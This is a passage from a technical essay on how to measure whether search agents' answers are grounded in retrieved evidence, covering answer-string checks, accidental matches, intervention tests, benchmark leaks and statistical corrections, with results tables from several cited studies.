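The full labels in D-MERIT also contain errors. GPT-4 assigned them, and human raters agreed with it 84.7% of the time. The experiment also tests retrievers on list questions, while most benchmarks with one labelled passage use questions with one answer. The general problem still applies to agents, though. *BrowseComp-Plus* used OpenAI's o3 model to search for evidence, which people then verified, so its recall score could favour agents that search like o3.

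Single-answer benchmarks also have gaps in their labels. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions about long documents with text and images, and found that 28.1% of the questions could be answered using only a passage outside the gold set. An agent that relied on such a passage would be grounded but would get no credit for its evidence.

### Recommendations and syntheses

A recommendation has no fixed set of correct items, whereas a list question has one even if nobody has labelled every item. *RecToolBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,288 requests for electronics, restaurants and other places, built from real users' records. A language model wrote each request and then made it vaguer, but each task still has one target item. In one request, the user has saved several products and can't remember which one they wanted, but thinks it had around four stars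 and cost less than $30 or $40.

Many products could fit that description. If ten fit equally well, an agent that always picks one of them will match the target only 10% of the time. Checking whether the target appears in the tool output doesn't solve this. The check returns 1 if a search lists the target among twenty products, even if the agent recommends another product and invents its features. It returns 0 if the agent recommends a suitable product for well-supported reasons but the target never appeared in the output.

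These questions need a different definition of grounding. If the agent recommends a speaker because it costs $32, has 4.2 stars and gets praise for its sound, the tool output should support each reason and show that the speaker meets the user's constraints. If the agent calls it the best of the saved products, the tool output also needs to contain evidence about the others.

RecToolBench scores target hits and grounding separately. A model judge rates how much of the final answer the tool output supports. A later section discusses how reliable such judges are. The table gives results for tasks in which each tool call depends on an earlier one.

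| Model | Found the target | Grounding score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.0% | 0.548 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.3% | 0.332 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.8% | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.1% | 0.473 |

Target hits are a poor substitute for a grounding score. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were within four points of each other on target hits, but GPT-5.4's grounding score was almost twice as high. Gemma rarely found the target, yet its grounding score was more than double Mistral's. Of the six small models in the study, the three with the most hits had the three lowest grounding scores. The two measures are still somewhat related, since the larger models did better than most of the small ones on both.

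On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.4 found the target only 54.1% of the time, but some of its misses may have been reasonable recommendations. The researchers read its runs and found no clear mistake in 18.5% of them. They say these runs were either correct or failed for reasons such as an ambiguous request.

#### Weak signals in many files

A question that calls for synthesis can have one right answer even when no document contains anything close to it. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on more than 2,000 personal files belonging to three composite users. Most of its 581 questions ask for facts. The rest, called profiling questions, ask about a user's habits, preferences or plans.

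One profiling question asks what the user usually does each week for their health. The evidence is spread over calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails. A single run in the log doesn't show a routine, but runs on the same day every week, with matching calendar entries, suggest one. An agent could find all of this and describe the routine correctly, but the check would still return 0 unless a file happened to contain the gold answer's wording.

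The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 48.3% of the profiling questions correctly, compared with 62.8% of the factual ones. Search-R1, a model trained to search, fell from 25.3% on factual questions to 5.0% on profiling. The profiling results seem to come from about 20 questions per user, so small differences between systems mean little. On the health question, ChatGPT's agent mode found genuine health records and relied on words that were in the files, but it described the routine of the user's pet instead of the user's own.

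HippoCamp scores evidence by comparing the files an agent retrieved with a gold set, and a model judge scores the answer. The two scores often diverge. On factual questions, an agent running on GPT-5.2 answered 48.2% correctly, but its F1 for files was only 24.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it was relying on knowledge from training. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model can't have learned much about the private files of a composite person. The agent may also have guessed well or found the same facts in files outside the gold set, as happens in *One Fact, Many Places*.

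### Can the check look for intermediate values instead?

A defender of string matching can reply that most of these questions can be split into smaller ones with short answers. The bakery's records contain 14, 9, 21, 17 and 12, though not their total. A benchmark could store those five values, look for each in the tool output, and recompute the sum.

MoNaCo shows that people can prepare such values on a large scale. Trained workers broke each of its 1,315 questions into steps. Other workers answered the resulting 90,773 intermediate questions from Wikipedia and recorded the page, the section and the sentence or table column that contained each answer. A program then computed each final answer from the intermediate ones. The location matters because a small number like 9 appears on almost any page, so searching for the value alone would produce even more chance matches than searching for the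 total.

This works best for sums and counts over a fixed set of records, especially if the agent also calculates with a program. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) turns documents into structured records in advance and answers each question with a formal query, so in principle anyone can inspect the records behind a total. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) stores the plan for each calculation over an agent's logs. Rerunning the plans for 2,459 questions reproduced exactly the same evidence every time. This makes the calculation easy to audit, though a wrong plan would give the same wrong result every time.

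But many intermediate answers are no easier to match than the final one. In MoNaCo, 40,125 (44%) of the intermediate questions are yes/no questions, and another 8,549 ask for lists. The lists have 16 items on average, and MoNaCo keeps only the items on which two workers agreed, so the gold list omits any correct item that one of them missed.

An agent can also reach the answer in another way. If the shelter's newsletter reports that the bakery gave 73 loaves that week, an agent that reads only the newsletter is fully grounded but retrieves none of the five stored values. Wolfson and colleagues note that a question can have several valid breakdowns, depending on the source. RecToolBench provides no reference sequence of tool calls for its hardest tasks for a similar reason. Stored values also go out of date. About half of MoNaCo's questions have answers that should stay the same, but 34.1%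 have answers that change every few years and 16.1% every year.

Even when an agent has all the values it needs, it may combine them wrongly. When Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the gold evidence for MoNaCo's questions, the models scored only about 59% F1. In a similar test on *BrowseComp-Plus*, whose questions need far fewer documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly. The main difficulty in *BrowseComp-Plus* is finding the evidence. A MoNaCo question also requires the agent to combine evidence from 43 pages on average, so a benchmark for such questions has to check the calculation as well as the values.

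For recommendations, the approach works as far as the user's criteria are explicit. One MoNaCo question asks which traditional Bulgarian dishes would suit someone who is allergic to eggs and dairy. A benchmark can store each dish's ingredients and check whether the agent found them. HippoCamp asks for "a good plan" for a particular afternoon. A benchmark can store the user's existing appointments and reject any plan that clashes with them. But many different plans would fit around those appointments, and a benchmark can't use stored values to determine which of them are good.

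## When does it find the string although the answer is not grounded?

One source of false credit is an accidental match, like the 73 in the bakery's address. Another is memory, when the tool output supports the answer but the agent already knew it and would have given it anyway. False credit can also come from a leak, when the agent finds a web page that reproduces the benchmark's question and its answer.

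### Accidental matches

Let $q$ be the probability that a passage contains the gold answer even though it does not support it. Suppose an agent reads $n$ such passages. Assume also that $q$ is the same for all of them and that they are independent, so that a match in one passage makes a match in another neither more nor less likely. Each passage lacks the string with probability $1-q$, and all $n$ lack it with probability $(1-q)^n$. This gives

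$$P(\text{at least one accidental match}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Chance per passage, $q$ | 10 passages | 100 passages | 300 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An agent that reads more therefore scores higher even if it finds no more evidence. Suppose $q$ is 1% and two agents each retrieve real support for 40% of the questions, all of which the check counts correctly. On the other 60%, one agent reads 10 passages per question and the other reads 100. The first agent scores 46% and the second 78%, though they are equally well grounded.

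Assuming that passages are independent probably makes the problem look bigger than it is. The same text often appears on several web pages. If the 100 passages are ten articles that each appear on ten sites, the chance of an accidental match is about 10%, not 63%. The value of $q$ also varies between questions, from close to 1 for the answer "no" to close to 0 for a rare surname. If $q$ is 10% for one question in ten and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but reading 100 passages produces an accidental match on only about 10% of the questions.

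However, agents search for the subject of the question, so the pages they read are much more likely than random pages to mention the gold answer in passing. The winemaking article, for example, names Vesuvius because it is about the countryside around Pompeii. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

#### A measured case

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that show how often such matches happen. Its agents operated PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water, and answered multiple-choice questions such as what the pH is after a particular reaction step. The program's reports can exceed 800,000 characters. To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers wrote software that searched for the correct value in the simulator's output and in whatever part of it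 had reached the agent. This search resembles the answer-string check, but it also accepted longer numbers that round to the correct value.

The researchers then read 58 of the runs with numerical answers and disagreed with the software on six. In five of those six (about 9% of the 58), the software had counted a matching number that belonged to another reaction step or another solution. The researchers had chosen the runs by outcome, mostly picking failures, so the rate for all runs could be quite different.

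Zhang and colleagues' answer key shows that the correct value appeared more than once in the reference report for 44 of the 137 numerical questions. For 22 of them, the reference output also contained the value of at least one wrong option, so a string search would have matched a wrong answer too. The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, which makes confusion more likely than it would be with names. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 93 questions whose correct value appeared only once, and their main results held. Other benchmark builders could do the same, or search the tool output for a plausible wrong answer to see how often the check passes by accident.

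Even when the match is genuine, the agent may not answer with the value it saw. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could read the report through a table of contents, but it often read a file of its own that gave the same results with more digits. In one set-up, it answered wrongly in about 18% of the runs where it had received the correct value. A typical mistake was to read a pH of 2.75065 and choose 2.750 instead of 2.751. When the researchers pasted the report into the model's input, the error rate was about 5%.

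### Searching for the agent's own answer

The check ignores the agent's answer, so an obvious fix is to search the tool output for that answer instead, as *AgentLTL* does for code. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested a more graded version in *Beyond Confidence*. They had an agent attempt each question eight times and used the overlap between each run's final answer and its documents to choose among the runs.

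Let $P$ be the full text of the final answer, usually a short report, and let $d$ be one of the documents the agent retrieved. Let $T$ turn a text into its set of distinct words, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "of". The score of a run is

$$w = \max_{d} \frac{|T(P) \cap T(d)|}{|T(P)|}.$$

If the report has 200 distinct words and the best-matching document contains 30 of them, the run scores 0.15. Each answer's total is the sum of the scores of the runs that gave it, and the answer with the highest total is selected.

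The method works well for choosing an answer. With the open search model Tongyi-DeepResearch on *BrowseComp-Plus*, it was right on 71.1% of the questions, compared with 62.0% for a simple majority vote and 65.7% for a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The advantage was largest on the 122 questions that only one or two of the eight runs had answered correctly, where it chose the right answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the confidence vote. Adding up to 16 irrelevant documents to each run did not change the vote's outcome. The score depends on many of the report's words occurring together in one document, so a stray match matters much less than it does for the answer-string check.

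Numbers and names separated correct runs from wrong ones much better than ordinary words did. The gap in score between correct and wrong runs was 0.145 when only numbers counted, 0.092 for capitalised names and 0.010 for ordinary words. This fits the formula for accidental matches, since a rare name has a low $q$ and an ordinary word has a high one.

But one of the researchers' own controls suggests that the score is a poor measure of what an individual agent did with its documents. They paired each final answer with documents from a different run on the same question, and the average gap between correct and wrong runs stayed at 0.080. Kook and colleagues explain that runs on the same question tend to retrieve the same relevant pages. That is plausible, but it also means that an answer can score well against documents its agent never read. When the researchers used documents from other questions,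 the gap fell to 0.025, so the score does reflect whether the documents are on the right subject.

#### Where a wrong answer scores higher

At least one run was correct on 616 of the questions, and the vote failed on 26 of these. In 24 of the 26, a wrong run had retrieved documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

One of these questions asks for a cricket match that fits nine conditions about the batting. The gold answer is the 31st match of the 2013 Indian Premier League. A run that named the 2019 World Cup scored 0.235, while the two correct runs scored 0.165 and 0.141. In the wrong run, the agent had read a lot about the World Cup and repeated many real statistics from those pages, but they were about a different tournament from the one in the gold answer.

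Another question is about a child reported missing several times between 2014 and 2018. It asks what colour shirt the police described in 2018, and the gold answer is "Red". The one correct run scored 0.109. Six of the seven wrong runs scored higher, between 0.142 and 0.209, and the seventh scored 0. Kook and colleagues say the six scored higher because they quoted the police reports at length, while the correct answer is a single word. The answer-string check would hardly do better, because "red" is so common that it would probably occur in the tool output of most of these runs.

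The researchers also told a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to reply with only a name or other short phrase, which cut the typical final answer from 254 words to two. With answers this short, the score only measures whether the agent's answer appears in its own documents. It did for 99% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers match so often because agents tend to pick them from the pages they read.

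These two rates determine how much a match is worth. In this experiment, 44.2% of the runs were correct. If the rates hold for all of them, 1,000 runs would divide as follows:

| | Answer found in the documents | Answer not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 438 | 4 |
| **Wrong answers** | 446 | 112 |

Finding the agent's answer string raises the chance that the answer is correct only from 44% to about 50%, while not finding it lowers the chance to about 4%. For short answers that an agent can copy from a page, a failed match is therefore a useful warning, but a successful match is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. These figures are approximate because they come from the 77% of runs whose answers were actually short.

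### Answers from memory

Testing whether an agent used its evidence requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to delete the evidence, as in *Bridge Evidence*. But if the agent also knows the answer from memory, its answer may stay the same after the deletion, and it will seem to have ignored the page even if it read it carefully.

Replacing the evidence avoids this by making the page conflict with the model's memory. Suppose someone edits the news story to say that Mount Etna buried Pompeii. An agent that answers "Etna" is following the page, and one that still answers "Vesuvius" is probably relying on memory.

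Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, used this test to evaluate small search agents. Search-G1 is a training method that rewards correct answers, with extra credit if the answer depends on retrieved text and the model could not have answered without searching. The test has four steps:

1. Take a run in which the agent searched and answered correctly.
2. In the retrieved documents that contain the gold answer, replace it with another name or value.
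3. Have the model answer again from the altered documents.
4. Record whether the new answer follows the replacement, stays the same or is something else.

The main measure is the share of answers that stay the same, so lower is better:

$$\text{unchanged share} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{follows}} + N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{other}}}$$

The researchers also had three annotators judge whether the retrieved evidence fully supported, partly supported or did not support 180 correct answers from each agent. The table shows results for agents based on Qwen2.5-3B. Prompted Search was not trained to search, while Search-R1 was trained mainly on whether its answers were correct.

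| Agent | Answer unchanged after replacement | Evidence fully supports the answer | Evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Search | 6.9% | 40.0% | 21.1% |
| Search-R1 | 4.9% | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 73.3% | 5.0% |

The replacement results are for Natural Questions. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the unchanged shares were 6.1%, 4.6% and 2.8%. Search-G1's lead over Search-R1 is statistically clear for both model sizes, but its lead over the best of the other trained agents is clear only for the larger model.

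#### Following a page and needing it

In the replacement test, over 90% of the answers changed when the documents did, which on its own suggests that memory is a minor problem. But in a set of 3,663 correct runs on Natural Questions, also with the 3B model, 45% of the answers stayed the same after the researchers removed the retrieved documents. These are not the runs in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large is probably due at least partly to the tests themselves.

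A model can follow a page without needing it. For example, it may answer "Etna" when the page says "Etna", but answer "Vesuvius" from memory when there is no page. Replacement tests whether the model follows the page, which matters if an agent might ignore a correction to an outdated fact. Deletion tests whether the model needs the page, and therefore whether the search contributed anything.

The agent's earlier reasoning could explain part of the difference, because the deletion test leaves it in place and it may already contain the answer. When Cheng and colleagues deleted the reasoning as well, the share of answers that changed in their sample rose only from 72.4% to 74.7%, so the reasoning explains little of the difference.

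They also measured how well word overlap between the answer and the evidence predicts whether deleting the evidence will change the answer. Given one answer that changes and one that does not, overlap ranks the pair correctly 58.9% of the time on Natural Questions and 60.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that reads the model's internal states reached 95.9% and 87.1%. Word overlap therefore captures very little of the information about evidence use that those internal states contain.

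#### Support is a separate question

The human judgments show why an intervention can't substitute for checking support. Prompted Search kept its answer in only 6.9% of the replacement tests, yet the annotators found no support for 21.1% of its correct answers and only partial support for another 38.9%. An agent can take a name from a page that doesn't justify the answer. If someone changes "Vesuvius" to "Etna" in the winemaking article and the agent then answers "Etna", it has used the article, even though the article supports neither answer.

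Cheng and colleagues also report a combined score, TC, that is harder to interpret. An answer that follows the replacement earns 1 point, an answer that stays the same earns 0.3, and any other answer earns 0.6. Correct answers given without searching also earn 1 point, so an agent can raise its average by searching less often. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-R1 scored 0.913 and Prompted Search scored 0.877. On a fixed set of 1,024 questions from the same benchmark, excluding answers given without searching, Search-R1 scored 0.534 and Prompted Search scored 0.608.

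The 0.534 is also hard to reconcile with the main results. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the replacement and $s$ the share that stay the same, the average score is

$$f + 0.3s + 0.6(1-f-s) = 0.6 + 0.4f - 0.3s.$$

For this to equal 0.534, $s$ must be at least 22%, even if no answer followed the replacement. In the main results for the same model and benchmark, it is 5.8%. The share of unchanged answers seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so small differences between published figures deserve little weight. Search-G1 comes first in both comparisons and in the table of human judgments, so its lead over these two agents is more believable than the exact percentages.

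### What an intervention can't settle

A page the agent used can look unused if another page contains the same answer. Suppose two news stories name Vesuvius and the agent relies on the first. If that story is deleted, the agent can still get the answer from the second. Deleting the stories one at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered. Search-G1's deletion test removes all the retrieved documents at once, which deals with duplicates but doesn't show which document the agent used.

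The replacement test handles duplicates only if it changes all of them. It finds the text to change by searching for the gold answer, so, like string matching, it misses any page that gives the answer in other words. That page can still lead the agent to the original answer. For the bakery's total, no record contains "73", so a tester would have to change one of the inputs instead. If Tuesday's record is changed from 9 loaves to 19, a grounded agent should answer 83. For a recommendation, the tester can't predict the new answer so simply, because changing the price of one speaker may or may not change which speaker is best.

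An agent that reads that Etna buried Pompeii has good reason to doubt the page and keep its original answer. The test counts this as a failure, though most users would prefer it. A changed answer, in turn, may only mean that the edit disrupted the model. Cheng and colleagues note that their main measure improves even when the answer changes to something unrelated to the replacement.

Whether the answer changes is also a crude measure of influence, because a document can make an answer more likely without being decisive. In a test of 100 runs, Kook and colleagues replaced each retrieved document with a short note saying it had been removed, then measured the probability the model assigned to the words it had originally written. Words that occurred in the documents lost about twice as much log-probability as other words (0.221 compared with 0.106). This method can detect partial influence,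 but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

None of these tests evaluates the agent's reasoning. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) label the individual steps of an agent's run according to whether the retrieved text supports them. In one run, the question was who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent retrieved a text saying the comedian Jack Dee had won. It then wrote that it still had to find the winner, kept searching and eventually answered "Jack Dee". The check would return 1, and the answer is correct.

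Shao and colleagues describe the reasoning as completely ungrounded, but that doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The agent may have taken the name from the first text, and only an intervention could help decide whether it did. Their labelling rule is also strict, since it counts a step as not grounded if it contains only a plan and no factual claim. This partly explains why even the best agent had grounded reasoning in only 27% of its steps. The case does show that the string can match and the answer can be correct even when no reader could follow the reasoning from the evidence to the answer.

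### Leaked benchmark pages

Benchmark questions end up on the web, sometimes with their answers. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find a copy of the dataset or a page that discusses it. The check then returns 1 because the gold answer is on the page. The agent may also pass the intervention tests, because it takes its answer from the page and would answer differently if the page changed.

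Whether an answer taken from an answer key is grounded depends on whether the key counts as evidence, since it states the answer but gives no reason to believe it. Either way, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have found the answer to a question that nobody had published.

*Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) separates this kind of leak from the more familiar one, in which a model sees benchmark questions during training. The dissertation audits both. It looks for benchmark questions in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, and in the results of SearxNG, a tool that combines several search engines. It counts pages that contain only the question separately from pages that also contain the answer. A page with only the question can't produce a match unless it mentions the answer by chance.

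The audit also records how high the leaked pages rank in search results and which websites they come from. A leaked page in first place is a greater risk than one far down the list, which an agent may never open. Long runs add to the risk because each new query may turn up a copy. Leaks can therefore favour agents that search more, as accidental matches do.

Exact matching works well for finding these leaks, because a copied question usually keeps its original wording and a long sentence is very unlikely to appear on an unrelated page. A developer can search the tool output for long stretches of the question and set aside any run that contains them. This search misses translations and paraphrases, and it can flag a harmless page that the question writer quoted.

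Another approach is to control what the agent can find. *BrowseComp-Plus*, for example, limits the agent to a fixed set of documents, which its builders can inspect for copies. Dammu instead generates new questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, so that different evaluations can use different questions. A new question has no published answer key for the agent to find, but the fact behind it may be old, so the agent may know the answer before it searches.

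## Where does the check work, and why does that not carry over to new kinds of question?

The check costs almost nothing, even on a million runs, and gives the same result every time, whereas a model judge's verdicts can change when its provider updates the model. The length or confidence of an agent's answer can't affect the result, because the check doesn't use that answer. When the check returns 1, anyone can look up the matching passage and see whether it supports the answer.

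Exact string matching also suits many factual questions. If the answer is a rare name that nearly every source writes the same way, the name will usually appear on pages that support the answer and not on others. The evidence that the check works is fairly good for such questions.

### Predicting correct answers

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared four ways of deciding whether a retrieved passage is relevant. Their system fetched 50 Wikipedia passages per question and passed them to T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, which was tiny even then. They labelled a passage as relevant if:

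- it contained the gold answer;
- it came from a page that KILT, a collection of benchmarks, lists as support for the answer;
- Mistral 7B, a small open model, judged it relevant; or
- T5-small answered correctly when it saw only that passage (their own method, eRAG).

They then measured how well retrieving at least one relevant passage predicted a correct final answer. The table gives the results for passages found by keyword search as Kendall's tau, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

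| How the passage got its label | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the gold answer | 0.325 | 0.232 | 0.375 |
| KILT page labels | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.014 | 0.032 | −0.016 |
| eRAG | 0.519 | 0.426 | 0.619 |

The first row shows the answer-string check applied to a single search. It did better than the KILT labels and the model's labels, and the ranking was the same when a neural retriever replaced keyword search.

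The comparison favors the check, though, because Salemi and Zamani scored the final answers by exact match. If a passage gives the answer in other words, the check misses it, and exact match will probably also reject the answer that T5-small draws from it. This shared error raises the correlation between the two measures. The KILT labels were also coarse, because every 100-word passage from a listed page counted as relevant, even if it had nothing to do with the question.

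Mistral 7B may have done badly partly because a lenient judge will accept at least one of 50 passages for almost any question. But its labels also did worse than the string test on measures that account for the order of the passages. A weak model judge can therefore be worse than the string test alone, although this model is now very old.

Correlations of 0.23 to 0.38 are still modest. They rose to between 0.31 and 0.40 when Salemi and Zamani scored how high the first matching passage ranked, which a yes/no check ignores. The correlations fell for all methods as the system retrieved more passages, so the check may be less reliable for agents that read hundreds. Similarly, *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that scores that count separate pieces of information predict answer quality well, but that repeated searching can weaken the link.

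The check also ignores misleading text. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested newer models with a measure that also accounts for distracting passages. This measure's correlation with answer accuracy was on average 36% higher than that of NDCG, a standard ranking score.

Salemi and Zamani also used a fact-checking benchmark and a dialogue benchmark, but could not compute the check for either. The documents don't contain the verdict labels expected in fact-checking or the long replies expected in dialogue.

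### Detecting support

A measure can predict correct answers without detecting support, because models often answer correctly without support from the retrieved text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes/no questions.

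The same study tested the check directly. People labelled 115 pairs, each a question and a retrieved text, by whether the text was sufficient for a definite answer. The researchers deliberately made the set hard, for example by adding closely related text that did not settle the question. They then compared several automatic methods with the human labels. The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

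| Method | Accuracy | Sufficient texts accepted | Insufficient texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 93.0% | 58 of 62 | 4 of 53 |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that decides whether a text supports a given claim | 82.6% | 45 of 62 | 3 of 53 |
| Text contains the gold answer | 80.9% | 47 of 62 | 7 of 53 |

The string test came within two points of TRUE-NLI, a model with 11 billion parameters. Joren and colleagues write that the test "works surprisingly well", which seems fair for a few lines of code.

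The check still missed 24% of the sufficient texts and accepted 13% of the insufficient ones. Some of the misses may not be due to wording, because the study counts a text as sufficient if it supports any plausible answer, even one that differs from the gold answer. The sample is also small, and each item is a single text rather than the output of a whole run, where chance matches are more likely.

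### Entities in a knowledge graph

Wording matters much less when the agent searches a knowledge graph, because the graph stores each person or place as a single entity, whatever names it goes by. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded how often the gold answer was among the entities an agent's queries returned, which is the answer-string check with entities in place of strings. They also measured evidence coverage. The results below are for GTSQA, a benchmark with 1,622 test questions over the Wikidata graph.

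| Agent | Correct answers | Gold answer returned | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 39.3% | 35.7% | 25.4% |
| ToG | 42.4% | 51.0% | 37.3% |
| KG-R1 | 47.7% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| FoG-4B, the paper's own agent | 50.5% | 65.3% | 58.6% |

PoG answered 39.33% of questions correctly, 3.63 percentage points more than the share for which it retrieved the gold answer. So at least $3.63/39.33 = 9.2\%$ of its correct answers never appeared in anything it retrieved. The share could be higher, because PoG may have retrieved the gold answer for some questions it got wrong. For the other three agents, the same subtraction gives no minimum, but they may have answered some questions from memory too.

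The check works best here, and it ranks the four agents in the same order as evidence coverage does. A 0 is strong evidence that the agent did not get the answer from the graph, but a 1 is weaker evidence that it did. For example, one question in another of the study's benchmarks is who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999. A path that links a politician to the office reaches a possible answer, but it doesn't show that this person held the office in 1999.

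### The same agent on new questions

All these tests mostly use questions with short answers that some source is likely to state. To see what happens on other questions, it helps to separate what the agent does from what the check does. Let $g$ be the share of runs that are grounded. Let $s$ be the share of grounded runs that pass the check, and $f$ the share of ungrounded runs that pass. The average score is

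$$h = gs + (1-g)f.$$

This is the earlier formula $S = G - M + F$ written with rates, where $M = g(1-s)$ and $F = (1-g)f$. If sufficient text counts as grounding, $g$ is 54%, $s$ is 76% and $f$ is 13% in the test by Joren and colleagues. The formula then gives a score of 47%, seven points below $g$.

Now take an agent that is grounded in 80 of every 100 runs, on two kinds of question. The pass rates are invented.

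| | Looking up a stated fact | Calculating a total |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded runs | 80 | 80 |
| Grounded runs that pass | 76 ($s$ = 95%) | 24 ($s$ = 30%) |
| Ungrounded runs that pass | 2 of 20 ($f$ = 10%) | 2 of 20 ($f$ = 10%) |
| Score | 78% | 26% |

The score falls by 52 points even though the agent is just as well grounded as before. A developer who sees only the scores will probably conclude that the agent can't handle unfamiliar questions. Changing the mix of questions has the same effect on a smaller scale. If questions about totals go from 10% to 50% of a benchmark, this agent's score drops from 73% to 52%.

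The error can also hide a real decline in grounding. Suppose grounding falls from 80% to 40%, but $f$ rises from 10% to 70% because the new questions have common words as answers and the agent reads far more pages. If $s$ stays at 95%, the score rises from 78% to $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 80\%$.

### Correcting the score with old error rates

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be solved for the grounded share:

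$$g = \frac{h-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges, but the algebra is the same for any yes/no grader. For the fact questions above, it gives $(0.78-0.10)/(0.95-0.10) = 80\%$, which is right.

Suppose the developer measured $s$ and $f$ on the fact questions and reuses them for the totals. The estimate is $(0.26-0.10)/(0.95-0.10) = 19\%$. The true share is 80% and the uncorrected score was 26%, so the correction makes the estimate worse. With the correct value for the totals, $s = 0.30$, the estimate is $(0.26-0.10)/(0.30-0.10) = 80\%$.

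Lee and colleagues worked out that the correction still works when the true share changes, as long as the grader passes good and bad cases at the same rates as before. In a simulation, they held the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied that of the human-labelled data between 25% and 75%. This correction stayed unbiased, while the other methods they compared did not. The grader's old pass rates may therefore still be good enough if new questions are harder for the agent but have the same kind of answer, but not if the answers change from names to totals.

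People have to read some of the new runs to get the right rates, which is the work the check was supposed to save. Even then, the estimate can be very imprecise, because dividing by $s-f$ magnifies the random error in $h$. With 500 runs and exactly known rates, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the fact questions and 19 points for the totals. If $s$ equals $f$, no correction is possible, because the score is the same whatever the agent does. Questions whose gold answer is "no" come close to this, since almost every run passes.

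### When two agents swap places

Developers often care more about which of two agents is better than about an exact score. But agents that work differently can have different values of $s$ on the same questions.

In the bakery example, one agent finds the weekly total by retrieving the daily records and adding them up, while the other looks for a newsletter that states it. The numbers are again invented.

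| | Agent that calculates | Agent that quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded runs, $g$ | 90% | 60% |
| Grounded runs that pass, $s$ | 20% | 95% |
| Ungrounded runs that pass, $f$ | 10% | 10% |
| Score | 19% | 61% |
| Estimate using the second agent's rates for both | 11% | 60% |

The agent that calculates is 30 points better than the agent that quotes, but it scores 42 points lower. If the developer corrects both scores with the rates measured on the agent that quotes, the agent that calculates falls 49 points behind.

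Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though with model judges rather than a string check. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

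This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. When Fiedler used this correction with separate rates for each model, it removed the false certainty but made the results much less informative. For one judge, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which also needs human labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

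### Matching rules instead of answers

*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares exact matching with how useful the retrieved text was. The study matches policy rules, not answers, so its figures aren't error rates for the answer-string check. But it addresses the closely related question of how useful a retriever is if it rarely finds the one text that the benchmark expects.

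The data come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Before an agent takes an action such as cancelling a booking, a separate classifier decides whether to allow it, ask for more verification or refuse. The main classifier was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. It read a short summary of the customer's request, the facts so far, the type of action and one policy rule. In training, that rule was always the one that governed the case according to the benchmark.

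For the test, the researchers changed only the rule given to the classifier. A retriever ranked the airline's 122 candidate statements by similarity to the request and the facts, and the classifier received the top one. The top-ranked statement was the expected rule in 6 of 85 cases (7%). The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions, which counts each decision equally.

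| Rule given to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The expected rule | 0.604 |
| The top retrieved statement | 0.580 |
| A random statement other than the expected rule | 0.315 |
| None | 0.206 |

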